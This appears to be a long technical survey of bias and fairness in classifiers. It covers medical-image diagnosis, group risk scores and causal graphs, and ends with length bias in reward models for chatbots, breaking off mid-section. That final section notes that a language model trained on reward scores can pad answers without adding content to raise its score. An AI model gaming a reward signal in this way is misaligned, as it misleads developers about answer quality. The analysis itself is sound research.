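The example for prevalence is a classifier that predicts biopsy results from pictures of skin lesions. The dataset contains only people who reached a dermatology clinic, and access to clinics differs between racial groups. Suppose 10% of one group's lesions in the dataset are malignant and 30% of the other's. If a certain appearance is three times as common among malignant lesions as among benign ones, a lesion with that appearance has a 25% chance of being malignant in the first group and a 56% chance in the second. The group changes the odds as the background did for the birds.

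In the annotation example, a language model extracts labels from radiology reports. Suppose it misses 40% of the diseases described in Spanish reports and none of those in English reports. A scan that clearly shows disease then has a 100% chance of a positive label at an English-speaking hospital and a 60% chance at a Spanish-speaking one. An image classifier can learn this difference from traces the scanner leaves in the image.

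### Correlated with the label but "unbiased"

Under this definition, a group feature can be strongly correlated with the label in an unbiased dataset. The cats-and-dogs training set is unbiased if the signal reveals the label perfectly, because fur colour then adds no information. If the photographs are unclear, a dataset of the same animals is biased. Similarly, a difference in prevalence between groups makes a dataset biased only if the image leaves some doubt about the disease.

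The definition is about what an ideal classifier would learn from the data. A real network might still rely on fur colour in an unbiased dataset because its training is imperfect. *No Fair Lunch* calls such errors "algorithmic bias" and sets them aside.

### Why removing the group can't help on the same distribution

*Fair representation learning* tries to remove information about the group from the representation R while keeping as much other information as possible. Its most common form requires R ⟂ B. Its inventors wanted equal rates of positive predictions in all groups, and some loss of accuracy may be acceptable for that purpose. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ask whether the method also makes sense when the aim is accurate diagnosis in every group.

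They define two goals using mutual information, I(U; V), which measures how much U reveals about V:

```
effective:   I(B; R_ordinary) > I(B; R_fair) = 0      in training
harmless:    I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; S, X_B)              in deployment
```

A fair representation is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it keeps everything in the image that helps predict the label.

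The argument assumes that the image can be divided into S and X_B, and that ordinary training produces a representation that depends on exactly the parts of the image needed to predict the label. The second assumption is an idealisation that presumes unlimited data and successful training.

Under these assumptions, the method can work only if the training data are biased. If they were unbiased, X_B would add nothing to the prediction, so an ordinarily trained model would not use it. Jones and colleagues conclude that the model's representation would then already be independent of the group, so the method would have nothing to remove.

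Harmlessness requires unbiased deployment data. According to their Lemma 4.2, a representation that is independent of the group depends on S alone, and therefore can't reveal more about the label than S does:

```
I(Y; R_fair)  ≤  I(Y; S)
I(Y; S, X_B)  =  I(Y; S) + I(Y; X_B | S)
```

If the representation is harmless, the two left-hand sides are equal, so the last term must be zero. This is the definition of an unbiased distribution.

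A fair representation can't be both effective and harmless if training and deployment share one distribution, because that distribution would have to be both biased and unbiased. Jones and colleagues call this result futility. The method can improve accuracy only if the training data contain a bias that disappears in deployment. The researchers suggest this is why earlier comparisons on randomly split datasets, where the training and test data share a distribution, found no consistent gain over ordinary training.

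The result may not hold if ordinary training is not ideal. A network trained on too little data may use group features that have no predictive value, and removing them could then help. Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets.

### When the disease itself reveals the group

A representation can use X_B and still be independent of the group, if it uses X_B to cancel a dependence that comes from elsewhere. The proof of Lemma 4.2 doesn't account for this. It concludes that a representation independent of the group can't use X_B, on the grounds that X_B depends on the group. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the adversary made the output independent of the protected variable by giving that variable a negative weight. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante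 and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about patients. If a disease tends to look different in two groups, a network may have to treat similar patients from those groups differently to give both groups the same distribution of representations.

Using S alone isn't enough for independence either. Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which is much more common in women. A classifier that used only tumours to make its predictions would give far more positive results for women, so its output would be correlated with sex. In the graph, the group affects the disease and the disease affects S, so requiring R ⟂ B forces the network to discard or distort information about the disease.

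The cats-and-dogs theorem contradicts the other half of the argument in the same way. In that theorem, the training set counts as unbiased and the best classifier uses only the signal, yet its output is correlated with fur colour. So ordinary training on unbiased data doesn't always produce a representation that is independent of the group.

We can prove the futility result without Lemma 4.2 and without dividing the image into parts, if we assume that ordinary training keeps nothing unnecessary. If a fair representation is harmless, we can use it to compute P(Y | X), the probability of the label given the whole image. If the representation is also independent of the group, so is this probability. An ordinary representation that keeps only what is needed to compute P(Y | X) is therefore independent of the group too, so it has no group information to remove.

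It also gives a condition under which removal must do harm. Suppose the group adds no information about the label beyond what the image shows, for instance because the image reveals the group or settles the diagnosis. The average of P(Y | X) within a group then equals the share of positive labels in that group. If that share differs between groups, P(Y | X) can't be independent of the group, so a fair representation must do harm, even if the data are unbiased by the definition above.

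Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, use a known bound on the resulting errors. Let π₀ and π₁ be the prevalence in the two groups, and e₀ and e₁ the error rates of a classifier that predicts disease equally often in both. Then

```
e₀ + e₁  ≥  |π₀ − π₁|
```

If the classifier predicts disease for the same share q of patients in each group, its error rate in a group is at least the difference between q and that group's prevalence. With prevalences of 10% and 30%, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, however clear the images are.

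In their experiments, they removed half of the positive examples from one group to create or widen a difference in prevalence between groups. They then trained networks with either a marginal or a conditional independence constraint. Finally, they trained separate classifiers to predict the group from each network's representation.

| Dataset | Constraint on R | AUROC for the label | AUROC for the group |
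|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | None | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| | Marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| | Conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid in the lungs | None | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| | Marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| | Conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 |

On the census data, the marginal constraint removed nearly all the group information and reduced performance a lot. On the X-rays, performance fell by only 0.01, but the constraint left some information about sex in the representation, so removing all of it might lower performance further. The conditional constraint reduced performance only slightly on both datasets.

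The X-ray results also cast doubt on the assumption that ordinary training keeps only the information the label requires. The conditional constraint lowered the AUROC for sex from 0.98 to 0.60 with hardly any loss in diagnostic performance, so much of the information about sex in the ordinary network was unnecessary for diagnosis. This doesn't show that the network used that information for its predictions.

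Conditional independence allows groups to differ in how common a disease is, but not in how it presents. Suppose 50% of the ill patients in one group have severe disease, compared with 20% in another. A representation that records severity is then correlated with the group among ill patients. It can satisfy conditional independence only if it omits the difference in severity or represents some mild cases as severe. Petersen and colleagues add that a diagnosis may be harder in one group, for instance because dense tissue obscures the image. A good classifier should be less certain in that group, but a conditional constraint on the representation doesn't allow this.

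### How easily an image reveals the group

A classifier can treat groups differently only if it can tell them apart. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call the ease of doing this *subgroup separability*. Its role follows from splitting the prediction by group:

```
P(Y | X)  =  Σ over groups b:   P(Y | X, b) · P(b | X)
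```

If the image reveals the patient's group, P(b | X) is close to 1 for that group, and the classifier can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the classifier has to use one blend of these rules for all patients.

Jones and colleagues measured separability by training classifiers to recognise the group. They used five datasets of eye, skin and chest images, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and patient characteristic. The table below also shows the size of each dataset and the share of positive labels in each group.

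| Dataset | Group 0 / Group 1 | AUROC for the group | Positive labels, Group 0 / Group 1 | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (eye) | men / women | 0.642 | 24.0% / 19.0% | 420 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | men / women | 0.723 | 16.8% / 11.6% | 9,958 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | under 60 / 60 and over | 0.803 | 9.6% / 26.9% | 9,958 |
| PAPILA (eye) | under 60 / 60 and over | 0.812 | 6.5% / 30.4% | 420 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | lighter / darker skin | 0.891 | 14.9% / 10.3% | 16,012 |
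| CheXpert (chest) | under 60 / 60 and over | 0.920 | 87.1% / 94.2% | 127,118 |
| MIMIC (chest) | under 60 / 60 and over | 0.930 | 58.1% / 74.9% | 183,207 |
| CheXpert (chest) | White / non-White | 0.936 | 91.7% / 90.5% | 127,118 |
| MIMIC (chest) | White / non-White | 0.951 | 70.9% / 62.7% | 183,207 |
| CheXpert (chest) | men / women | 0.980 | 91.6% / 91.2% | 127,118 |
| MIMIC (chest) | men / women | 0.986 | 70.8% / 67.1% | 183,207 |

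They then imitated underdiagnosis by relabelling 25% of the positive training examples in Group 1 as negative, leaving the test labels unchanged. For each combination, they compared ten networks trained on the altered labels with ten trained on the original ones.

The formula shows which patients a classifier will miss. Suppose the classifier predicts disease whenever a positive label is more likely than not. If it can recognise Group 1, it learns probabilities for that group that are only 75% of the true ones, so it misses Group 1 patients whose true chance of disease is between 50% and 67%. Group 0 is unaffected. If it can't recognise the groups, and they are equally large and equally ill, it learns 87.5% of the true probability for everybody, so it misses patients in both groups, but only those whose true chance is between 50% and 57%.

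The results mostly fit this prediction. Accuracy in Group 1 fell more as separability rose, while Group 0 was largely unharmed. The one significant fall for Group 0 was among men in MIMIC. Jones and colleagues suggest that the network learned separate rules for men and women and so had less data for each. In the five combinations where the AUROC for predicting the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. However, these combinations come from the smaller datasets, where a fall is harder to detect.

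If separability is low, a fairness measure based on the difference between the groups may therefore not reveal a labelling problem, because both groups get the same slightly worse classifier.

Random mislabelling of this kind lowers every probability in a recognisable group by the same factor, so it does not change how patients rank within that group. The damage depends on the threshold for a positive prediction. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found this in the classification of breast density from mammograms. After mislabelling in the largest of three recognisable groups, the classifier's detection rate for positive cases in that group fell to 51.8% when the threshold was set using mislabelled validation data, but fell only slightly when the validation labels were correct. A modest set of checked validation labels may therefore repair much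 of the harm, even if the training labels stay wrong.

### 660 training runs

Jones and colleagues used the same eleven combinations to test fair representation learning. They trained on four versions of each dataset. One was unaltered, and the other three had a bias that affected half of the positive examples in Group 1:

- for presentation, they made the images less sharp;
- for prevalence, they removed the examples;
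- for annotation, they relabelled the examples as negative.

The experiments compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods, one enforcing marginal independence and the other conditional independence. With five runs each, this came to 660 trained networks, all tested on unaltered data.

When the training data were also unaltered, the marginal adversary left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in every combination, as the futility result predicts. When the training data were biased, it helped only with presentation bias and easily recognised groups, where accuracy in Group 1 rose by a few percentage points at most. It gave little benefit with the other two kinds of bias, and it did substantial harm where the groups were hard to recognise. The conditional adversary showed the same trends.

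Across all three kinds of bias, the adversary tended to do better when the groups were easier to recognise. The eleven combinations form 55 pairs, and in 44 of them the combination with higher separability had the better result for Group 0. Jones and colleagues suggest that when an image shows group information clearly, that information is easier to remove without damaging the rest of what the image shows.

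But these datasets also differ in size and type of image, and either difference could explain the trend just as well as separability. The six combinations with the highest separability all come from the two chest X-ray collections, which have at least 127,000 images each. The other datasets have between 420 and about 16,000. Varying the number of X-rays while keeping the groups the same would help to separate these explanations.

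Disease prevalence already differs greatly between groups in the unaltered data, which the experiments treat as unbiased. In all four comparisons by age, the older group is Group 1 and has more disease, so removing half of its positive examples brings the two groups' prevalence closer together. In MIMIC, the gap shrinks from about 17 percentage points to about 2. Marginal independence therefore fits the "biased" training set better than the "unbiased" test set in these comparisons. A poor result for the adversary here is weak evidence about its value when a training set exaggerates a difference between groups.

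The gain for presentation bias might also depend on how Jones and colleagues created the bias. They added artificial blur only to images of Group 1 patients with the disease, so the blur is a clue to both the group and the label. Training an adversary to remove clues to the group would therefore tend to remove the blur too. Images of patients scanned at a later stage of a disease would not have such a distinct mark.

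The weak result for annotation bias is harder to explain. Suppose a classifier can recognise women, and half of the ill women have a negative label. Even unmistakable cases in women then have only a 50% chance of a positive label, so the classifier never has good reason to predict disease for a woman. If it couldn't use sex, it would learn from the combined data that about 80% of unmistakable cases in CheXpert have a positive label, and it would diagnose them in women too. Removing sex from the representation should therefore help women a lot. Perhaps the adversary didn't remove it. Jones and colleagues checked the adversary's accuracy when they chose the training settings, but Parikh and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the finished representations and found that most well-known methods fail to remove group information accurately.

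### Which paths are legitimate?

All of these experiments treat the group's influence as something to remove, but in practice somebody has to decide whether it is. Jones and colleagues pair each of their problematic examples in *No Fair Lunch* with one in which the same arrow is legitimate:

| Difference between groups | Legitimate | Not legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density | Doctors refer patients for ultrasound at different stages in different places |
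| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Racial groups have unequal access to dermatology |
| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | Labels are less accurate for reports in some languages |

The two examples in each row can produce the same statistical pattern in the training data. In the skin clinic, 10% of one group's lesions were malignant and 30% of the other's. The second group might really have a higher risk, or its members might find it so hard to see a dermatologist that they come only when a lesion already looks dangerous. If the risk differs, a classifier should use group membership. If the difference comes from access, and the hospital plans to screen everyone, the same classifier will overestimate the second group's risk.

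The "no fair lunch" argument is that, for any training set, one can construct opposing causal models that fit the data equally well but require different classifiers. Any method for reducing bias therefore relies on a judgement about which causal paths are legitimate. Jones and colleagues conclude that medical experts, often together with an ethicist, must make that judgement. A rough guide is to imagine an unbiased deployment setting and ask whether the path would still exist there. Jones and Glocker's primer defines the fairest model as the one that performs best on a dataset without the unfair paths, which may be hypothetical.

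If a path is legitimate, *No Fair Lunch* recommends ordinary training, and sometimes giving the classifier the patient's age or sex directly. If it is not, the remedy depends on the mechanism. For prevalence, the options include collecting more data, resampling and fair representation learning. For annotation, the authors suggest relabelling the data consistently. They doubt presentation bias has any general remedy except better data.

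The later experiments gave almost the opposite result for fair representation learning, which helped only with presentation bias. Given how the researchers created the biases, this result isn't a strong reason to prefer the method for real differences in presentation. A better test would be to train a model on data with a natural bias and test it on data without that bias. But such data are rare, and as Jones and colleagues point out, anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it instead.

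## Risk scores for groups of patients: what an optimal predictor satisfies, and what data alone cannot show

Researchers often check a medical risk model by comparing its performance across groups of patients, and treat a difference as a sign of unfairness. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model can fail this check. They assume the goal is accurate prediction in every group, and use causal graphs to work out which independence conditions the optimal predictor meets.

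Here B is the patient's group and f is a score that estimates the probability of disease. The optimal score is P(Y=1 | X) if the model sees only the patient's other data, X, and P(Y=1 | X, B) if it also sees the group. Pfohl and colleagues compare two conditions:

```
separation:    f ⟂ B | Y      (conditional independence given the label)
sufficiency:   Y ⟂ B | f
```

Sufficiency means that among patients with the same score, the same share has the disease in every group. A score satisfies sufficiency if it is calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the patients in each group with a score of 30% have the disease.

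### Six graphs

In these graphs, a double arrow stands for an unobserved common cause, such as living conditions that differ between groups. Label shift corresponds to the differences in prevalence in medical images, and presentation shift corresponds to the differences in presentation.

| Setting | Graph | Sufficiency, X only | Sufficiency, X and group | Separation, X only | Separation, X and group |
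|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | B ↔ X → Y | yes | yes | no | no |
| Outcome shift | X → Y ↔ B | no | yes | no | no |
| Both of these | X → Y, with B ↔ X and B ↔ Y | no | yes | no | no |
| Label shift | B ↔ Y → X | no | yes | yes | no |
| Presentation shift | Y → X ↔ B | no | yes | no | no |
| Both of these | Y → X, with B ↔ X and B ↔ Y | no | yes | no | no |

"Yes" means that the optimal score always meets the condition on that graph. "No" means only that the graph doesn't guarantee it.

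Under covariate shift, blood pressure might differ between groups while a given blood pressure carries the same risk in each. The only path from B to Y runs through X, so conditioning on X blocks it, and P(Y=1 | X, B) = P(Y=1 | X) = f(X). For patients in group b with score r, the share with the disease is therefore

```
P(Y=1 | f=r, B=b)  =  E[ P(Y=1 | X, B=b) | f=r, B=b ]
                   =  E[ f(X) | f=r, B=b ]
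                   =  r
```

This is the same in every group, so the score satisfies sufficiency. If the model also takes the group as an input, f equals P(Y=1 | X, B) by definition, and the same calculation works on any graph.

Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. The only path from B to X runs through Y, so X ⟂ B | Y. A score computed from X alone must then satisfy f ⟂ B | Y, which is separation. This holds whether or not the score is optimal. The conditional test is correct for film reviews for the same reason. The argument fails if the model also takes the group as an input, because patients in different groups can then get different scores even if they have the same X and the same label.

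### A test that works equally well in both groups

Suppose two equally large groups have a prevalence of 10% and 40%, and a test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both. This means that it is positive for 80% of ill patients and negative for 80% of healthy ones. In the low-prevalence group, 8% of all patients are ill with a positive result and 18% are healthy with a positive result, so a positive result means a risk of 8/26, or 31%. The other risks follow in the same way:

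| Test result | Risk at 10% prevalence | Risk at 40% prevalence | Risk if the group is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31% | 73% | 57% |
| Negative | 3% | 14% | 8% |

This is label shift. A model that doesn't know the group gives a score of 57% to everyone who tests positive. It satisfies separation because 80% of ill patients in both groups get this score, but it fails sufficiency because the score is too high for one group and too low for the other. A model that knows the group gives the correct risks and satisfies sufficiency, but it fails separation because ill patients score 25% on average in one group and 61% in the other.

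If doctors diagnose everyone whose risk is above 50%, knowing the group raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. But it lowers the detection rate in the low-prevalence group from 80% to zero, because no patient there has a risk above 31%. If they treat everyone with a risk above 20%, knowing the group makes no difference, because both models select exactly the patients who test positive.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found that real decisions are often closer to the second case. They took three American risk models that use race, for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, and averaged race out of the scores. The new scores underestimated Black patients' risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, for example. Yet at least 95% of patients would have received the same recommendation. The rest had risks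 close to the threshold for intervening, where the benefits and drawbacks nearly cancel. If treating one ill patient counts as 1 unit of benefit, using race added 0.5 to 2 units per 10,000 people. The gain can be larger when treatment is scarce. It was about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients when statins were reserved for people whose cardiovascular risk exceeded 12%. These figures assume that the original models were accurate.

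### Nearly optimal scores and equal error rates

Trained models are never exactly optimal. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that a model whose error is close to the optimum must also be close to sufficiency. For squared error,

```
sufficiency gap  ≤  4 · √(error of f − error of the optimal score that knows the group)
```

The gap is the average difference, among patients with the same score, between the share who are ill overall and the share who are ill in the patient's own group. In the example, the score that ignores the group has a gap of about 0.11 and the bound is 0.51, so the bound can be loose. Liu and colleagues also show that if prevalence differs between groups and the label remains uncertain, a score close to the optimum must violate separation by at least a certain amount.

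They connect this to a dispute about a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that its false positive rates differed between Black and white defendants, and the score's makers replied that it was calibrated by race. Both claims can be true, since no score can satisfy both criteria except in special cases, such as when prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates.

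Sufficiency alone is weak evidence of a good model. A model can satisfy sufficiency by giving every patient the average risk of their group and ignoring everything else about them.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows that the best predictor satisfying separation can be built from the optimal score and the group alone. Given any classifier that satisfies separation, we can construct a new one that needs only the patient's score and group. For each patient, it draws a random patient with the same score and group and applies the original classifier to that person's data. Within a group, the score contains everything X can reveal about Y, so the joint distribution of prediction, label and group stays the same. The new classifier therefore has the same expected error and still satisfies separation.

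In practice, this means setting a threshold for each group, and sometimes choosing at random between two thresholds. In the example, we could keep the 50% threshold for the high-prevalence group and lower the other group's to 20%. The detection rate would then be 80% in both groups, and accuracy would fall from 85% to 80%.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores to estimate how much such constraints would cost a lender who profits when an applicant's chance of not defaulting is above 82%. The lender would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single threshold for all races, 92.8% with equal approval rates among people who would not default, 80.2% with full separation, and 69.8% with equal approval rates overall.

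### Explaining a difference in performance

None of the six graphs guarantees that an optimal predictor performs equally well in every group. Pfohl and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether a difference in performance between groups disappears after controlling for a variable.

Suppose the test in the example had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Its accuracy would be 72% in the low-prevalence group and 78% in the high-prevalence group. If we reweighted all the patients so that 10% were ill, accuracy in the combined data would also be 72%. The difference in prevalence therefore explains the difference in accuracy.

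The right control variable depends on the graph. For a model that doesn't see the group, it is X under covariate shift and Y under label shift. For an optimal model that does see the group, controlling for the score works on every graph. However, a bad model can still pass a test that uses the right control. Under covariate shift, any function of X passes after controlling for X, including one that is inaccurate for patients with high blood pressure because the training data contained few of them. If such patients are more common in one group, the model will perform worse for that group, which better training could have prevented.

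### What selection changes

The results above assume that the data represent the patients in deployment. If a patient's entry into the dataset depends only on X and the group, the optimal score that uses both is still correct, because inclusion adds no information about the label once X and the group are known.

If inclusion in the dataset depends only on the label, the scores are wrong but sufficiency still holds. If ill patients are twice as likely to be included as healthy ones, the odds of disease in the dataset are double the true odds for everyone, so in the example with the test, a true risk of 31% becomes a score of 47%, and 73% becomes 84%. Patients with the same score still have the same true risk, whichever group they belong to.

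This fails if inclusion depends on both label and group. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the dataset included 80% of the negative cases from each group, but only 50% of the positive cases from one group and 25% from the other. A person with a true risk of 50% then gets a score of 38% in one group and 24% in the other. Both scores are correct within the dataset, so testing the model on it can't reveal the problem.

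Pfohl and colleagues list separation as guaranteed in the full population only when there is label shift, the model doesn't see the group, and inclusion in the sample doesn't depend on the group. The last condition seems unnecessary, because a model trained on a distorted sample is still a function of X, and under label shift every function of X satisfies separation in the full population.

### Simulations and census data

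For each graph, Pfohl and colleagues generated 70,000 examples with one numerical feature and two groups. They trained ensembles of decision trees on 50,000 examples and tested them on the rest. Adding the group as an input improved the predicted probabilities in every setting except covariate shift and a case in which the feature almost revealed the group. Where the group helped, models without it were miscalibrated and violated sufficiency, and adding it corrected both problems. The results of the selection experiments also matched the theory. Because the researchers generated the data from the assumed graphs, these results confirm the derivations but don't show that real data fit the graphs.

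They also used California census records, grouped by race and ethnicity, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. For insurance, knowing the group improved predictions for nearly all groups, and differences between groups in the other inputs did not generally explain the differences in performance. For income, knowing the group helped less and the other inputs explained more. Covariate shift therefore describes the income task better than the insurance task, although the true causal graph is unknown.

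Without the group as an input, the income model violated sufficiency for the smallest group, which had 8,910 people out of about 950,000. Adding the group as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. A single model may have had too few examples from this group to learn how it differed.

### Two graphs with the same data

All these results depend on knowing the causal graph, and by the "no fair lunch" argument, data alone can't always identify it. Data alone also can't always show whether a predictor is acceptable. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a variable *resolving* if we accept the group's influence through it. A predictor has *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows leads from the group to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. They prove that no criterion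 based only on the joint distribution can, in general, determine whether the optimal predictor has unresolved discrimination.

The proof uses a pair of graphs that Hardt and colleagues introduced earlier. Let Y be +1 if a person repays a loan and −1 if not. Each noise term is normal with variance 1, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

```
Income graph:  B → X₁ → Y
  B  = +1 or −1, equally likely
  X₁ = B + 1 + noise with probability σ(2B), otherwise B − 1 + noise
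  Y  = +1 with probability σ(2·X₁), otherwise −1
  X₂ = X₁ − B

Profiling graph:  B → Y → X₂
  B  = +1 or −1, equally likely
  Y  = +1 with probability σ(2B), otherwise −1
  X₂ = Y + noise
  X₁ = X₂ + B
```

In the income graph, X₁ is income, and the group affects repayment only through income. In the profiling graph, X₂ is a record of financial activity, and X₁ is that record plus a bonus or penalty based on the group.

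The two graphs give the same joint distribution. In both, X₂ equals X₁ − B. In the profiling graph, X₁ equals B + Y + noise, so for a given B it has the same distribution as in the income graph. The odds of repayment start at e^(2B) for the group, and the record multiplies them by e^(2·X₂), which gives e^(2·X₁). The probability of repayment is therefore σ(2·X₁), as in the income graph.

The optimal score is therefore σ(2·X₁) in both graphs. Two applicants with X₂ = 0, one from each group, have scores of 88% and 12%. In the income graph, their scores differ because their incomes differ, which we may consider an acceptable reason. In the profiling graph, they have identical records, and the lender computes the score from the record and the group, so the whole difference comes from the group.

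The score satisfies sufficiency but fails separation in both graphs. Using X₂ alone would satisfy separation in both, and in the profiling graph it would remove the bonus. But in the income graph, it would give applicants with the same income different scores depending on their group.

The profiling graph doesn't by itself imply that Y is independent of B given X₁. This independence is a coincidence that holds only because the bonus has exactly the right size. If X₁ were X₂ + B/2, B would still help to predict repayment once X₁ was known, and a test could rule out the income graph. Many methods for learning graphs from data assume faithfulness, which means that such coincidences don't occur. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that designing a predictor naturally produces such coincidences. If X₁ is a score that somebody optimised using group membership, the bonus will have exactly this size.

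### Hidden causes in the Berkeley admissions data

Even without such a coincidence, hidden common causes can leave the question open. In 1973, graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into, and the rates within departments did not differ significantly. The comparison within departments rules out direct discrimination only if nothing unobserved affects both the choice of department and admission. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates could hide discrimination.

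Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, allow for such a hidden cause. If sex has no direct effect on admission, an inequality due to Pearl must hold for every department d:

```
  the larger of the two sexes' values of P(applies to d and gets in | sex)
+ the larger of the two sexes' values of P(applies to d and doesn't get in | sex)
≤ 1
```

A violation of the inequality would show a direct effect. Bhadane and colleagues prove that if the inequality holds everywhere, some model without a direct effect fits the data exactly, but models with a direct effect may fit too. A department can violate the inequality only if more than half of all male applicants or more than half of all female applicants apply to it. That is unlikely with 101 departments, so the test has little chance of detecting discrimination here.

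### What would settle the question

No test on observed data can always determine whether a classifier should ignore a feature. In the loan example, knowing where X₁ came from would be enough to decide. The income graph fits if X₁ came from a payslip, and the profiling graph fits if a lender calculated it from the applicant's record and group.

An experiment could also distinguish the two graphs. In the income graph, changing a person's X₁ from 0 to 1 would raise the chance of repayment from 50% to 88%. In the profiling graph, X₁ is only the result of a calculation, so changing it would not affect repayment.

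It is hard to say what intervening on a person's race or sex would mean. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest intervening on a *proxy* instead, such as the name on an application, and requiring that the distribution of scores stay the same. This still requires causal knowledge if the proxy affects other inputs. Suppose

```
P = B + noise          (the proxy)
X = B + P + noise      (another input)
```

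where B and both noise terms have variance 1. The score X − P doesn't change when we intervene on P. But a regression of X on P gives a slope of 1.5 instead of 1, because the group affects both. Subtracting 1.5·P would overcorrect, leaving a score that falls whenever P rises.

Even the correct causal graph may not determine what would have happened to an individual. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) therefore calculates bounds on counterfactual measures of fairness. These bounds generally widen as the assumptions weaken. The graph also doesn't determine whether a lender may refuse people for having a low income, which is a moral and legal question.

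## Answer length in human preference data: a bias feature in training language models

Developers train chatbots partly on human choices. Raters see a prompt and two answers, and choose the answer they prefer. A *reward model* f learns from these choices to give every answer a score, so that

```
P(rater chooses answer 1)  =  σ( f(answer 1) − f(answer 2) )
```

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), as in the loan example. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. A reward model is therefore a classifier whose input X is a prompt with two answers and whose label Y is the rater's choice. Developers then have a language model write answers to new prompts, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

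Raters tend to choose longer answers. In the 700,000 answer pairs used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the chosen answer was the longer one about 60% of the time, so a rule that only counts words would be right about that often. Reward models learn this pattern. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and score in 4,000 answers.

### Why longer answers win

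Let S be the difference in content quality between the two answers and B the difference in length. Several arrows could make B predict the rater's choice:

```
S → Y             raters prefer better content
S → B             better content often takes more words
B → Y             length itself sways raters
W → S,  W → B     the models that wrote the answers differ in both quality and wordiness
```

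A proof with every step filled in is more useful than one with gaps, and it is also longer. A hurried rater may take length as a sign of effort. And if the strongest model in the collection is also the wordiest, length will predict quality even where the extra words add nothing. Liu and colleagues show that ordinary preference data isn't always enough to determine whether length affects the choice. If length and quality were perfectly correlated, for example, a causal model with an arrow from length to the choice (B → Y) would fit the data as well as one without it.

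If length itself sways raters, the best predictor of their choices uses length, however accurately it evaluates the content. But developers want good answers rather than accurate predictions of raters' choices, so the reward model should ignore length here, even though this lowers its accuracy on the recorded labels. Annotation bias in medical images poses the same problem.

If length predicts the choice only because of content or the writer, S blocks every path between B and Y. A reward model that measures content perfectly then gains nothing from using length. One that measures it imperfectly can use length as extra evidence, but that evidence becomes unreliable once developers train a language model to get high scores, because the language model can add words without adding content. Whatever the source of the correlation, the score should rise when an answer gains a useful detail and stay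 the same when it gains only padding.

### When does the optimal reward model use length?

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates numerical ratings that depend only on content, Y = 2S + noise. The reward model sees the length and a noisy measurement of the content. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, although length has no effect on the rating. If content and length both have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the measurement noise has variance v, then

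```
weight on length  =  2ρv / (1 + v − ρ²)
```

With ρ = 0.6 and v = 0.5, this is also 0.53. It is zero only if length is uncorrelated with content or the measurement is exact.

The simulation's correction removes the part of both the rating and the measured content that length can predict, then relates what is left of the rating to what is left of the content. In a linear model, this gives measured content the same weight as before and leaves length out. Length therefore has zero weight because the modeller chose to exclude it, and excluding it makes the predictions less accurate on the training distribution.

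Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without using a separate reward model during training. They assume that the implied score is a weighted sum of features and that score differences are small. With one content feature and one length feature, both scaled so that their squared differences average 1, the weight on length with unlimited data is proportional to

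```
(m_B − ρ·m_S) / (1 − ρ²)
```

Here m_B and m_S are how far the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one, on average, in length and in content, and ρ is the correlation between the two differences. Moya and colleagues proved that the weight on length is generically nonzero if either m_B or ρ is nonzero. More data from the same source would not remove this weight.

"Generically" leaves out an important exception. If raters follow the σ formula using content alone, and the content feature is exact, then m_B = ρ·m_S and the weight on length is zero. This matches the result for clear photographs of cats and dogs. Length can get a nonzero weight if raters respond to it or if the features miss some of the content that correlates with it. The weight can be negative, as when longer answers have better content but don't win more often, because raters must then have favoured the shorter of two equally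 good answers.

### Training against a reward model that uses length

Even a small weight on length can matter a great deal once a language model is trained on the scores. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original language model. The best solution to this problem is known exactly:

```
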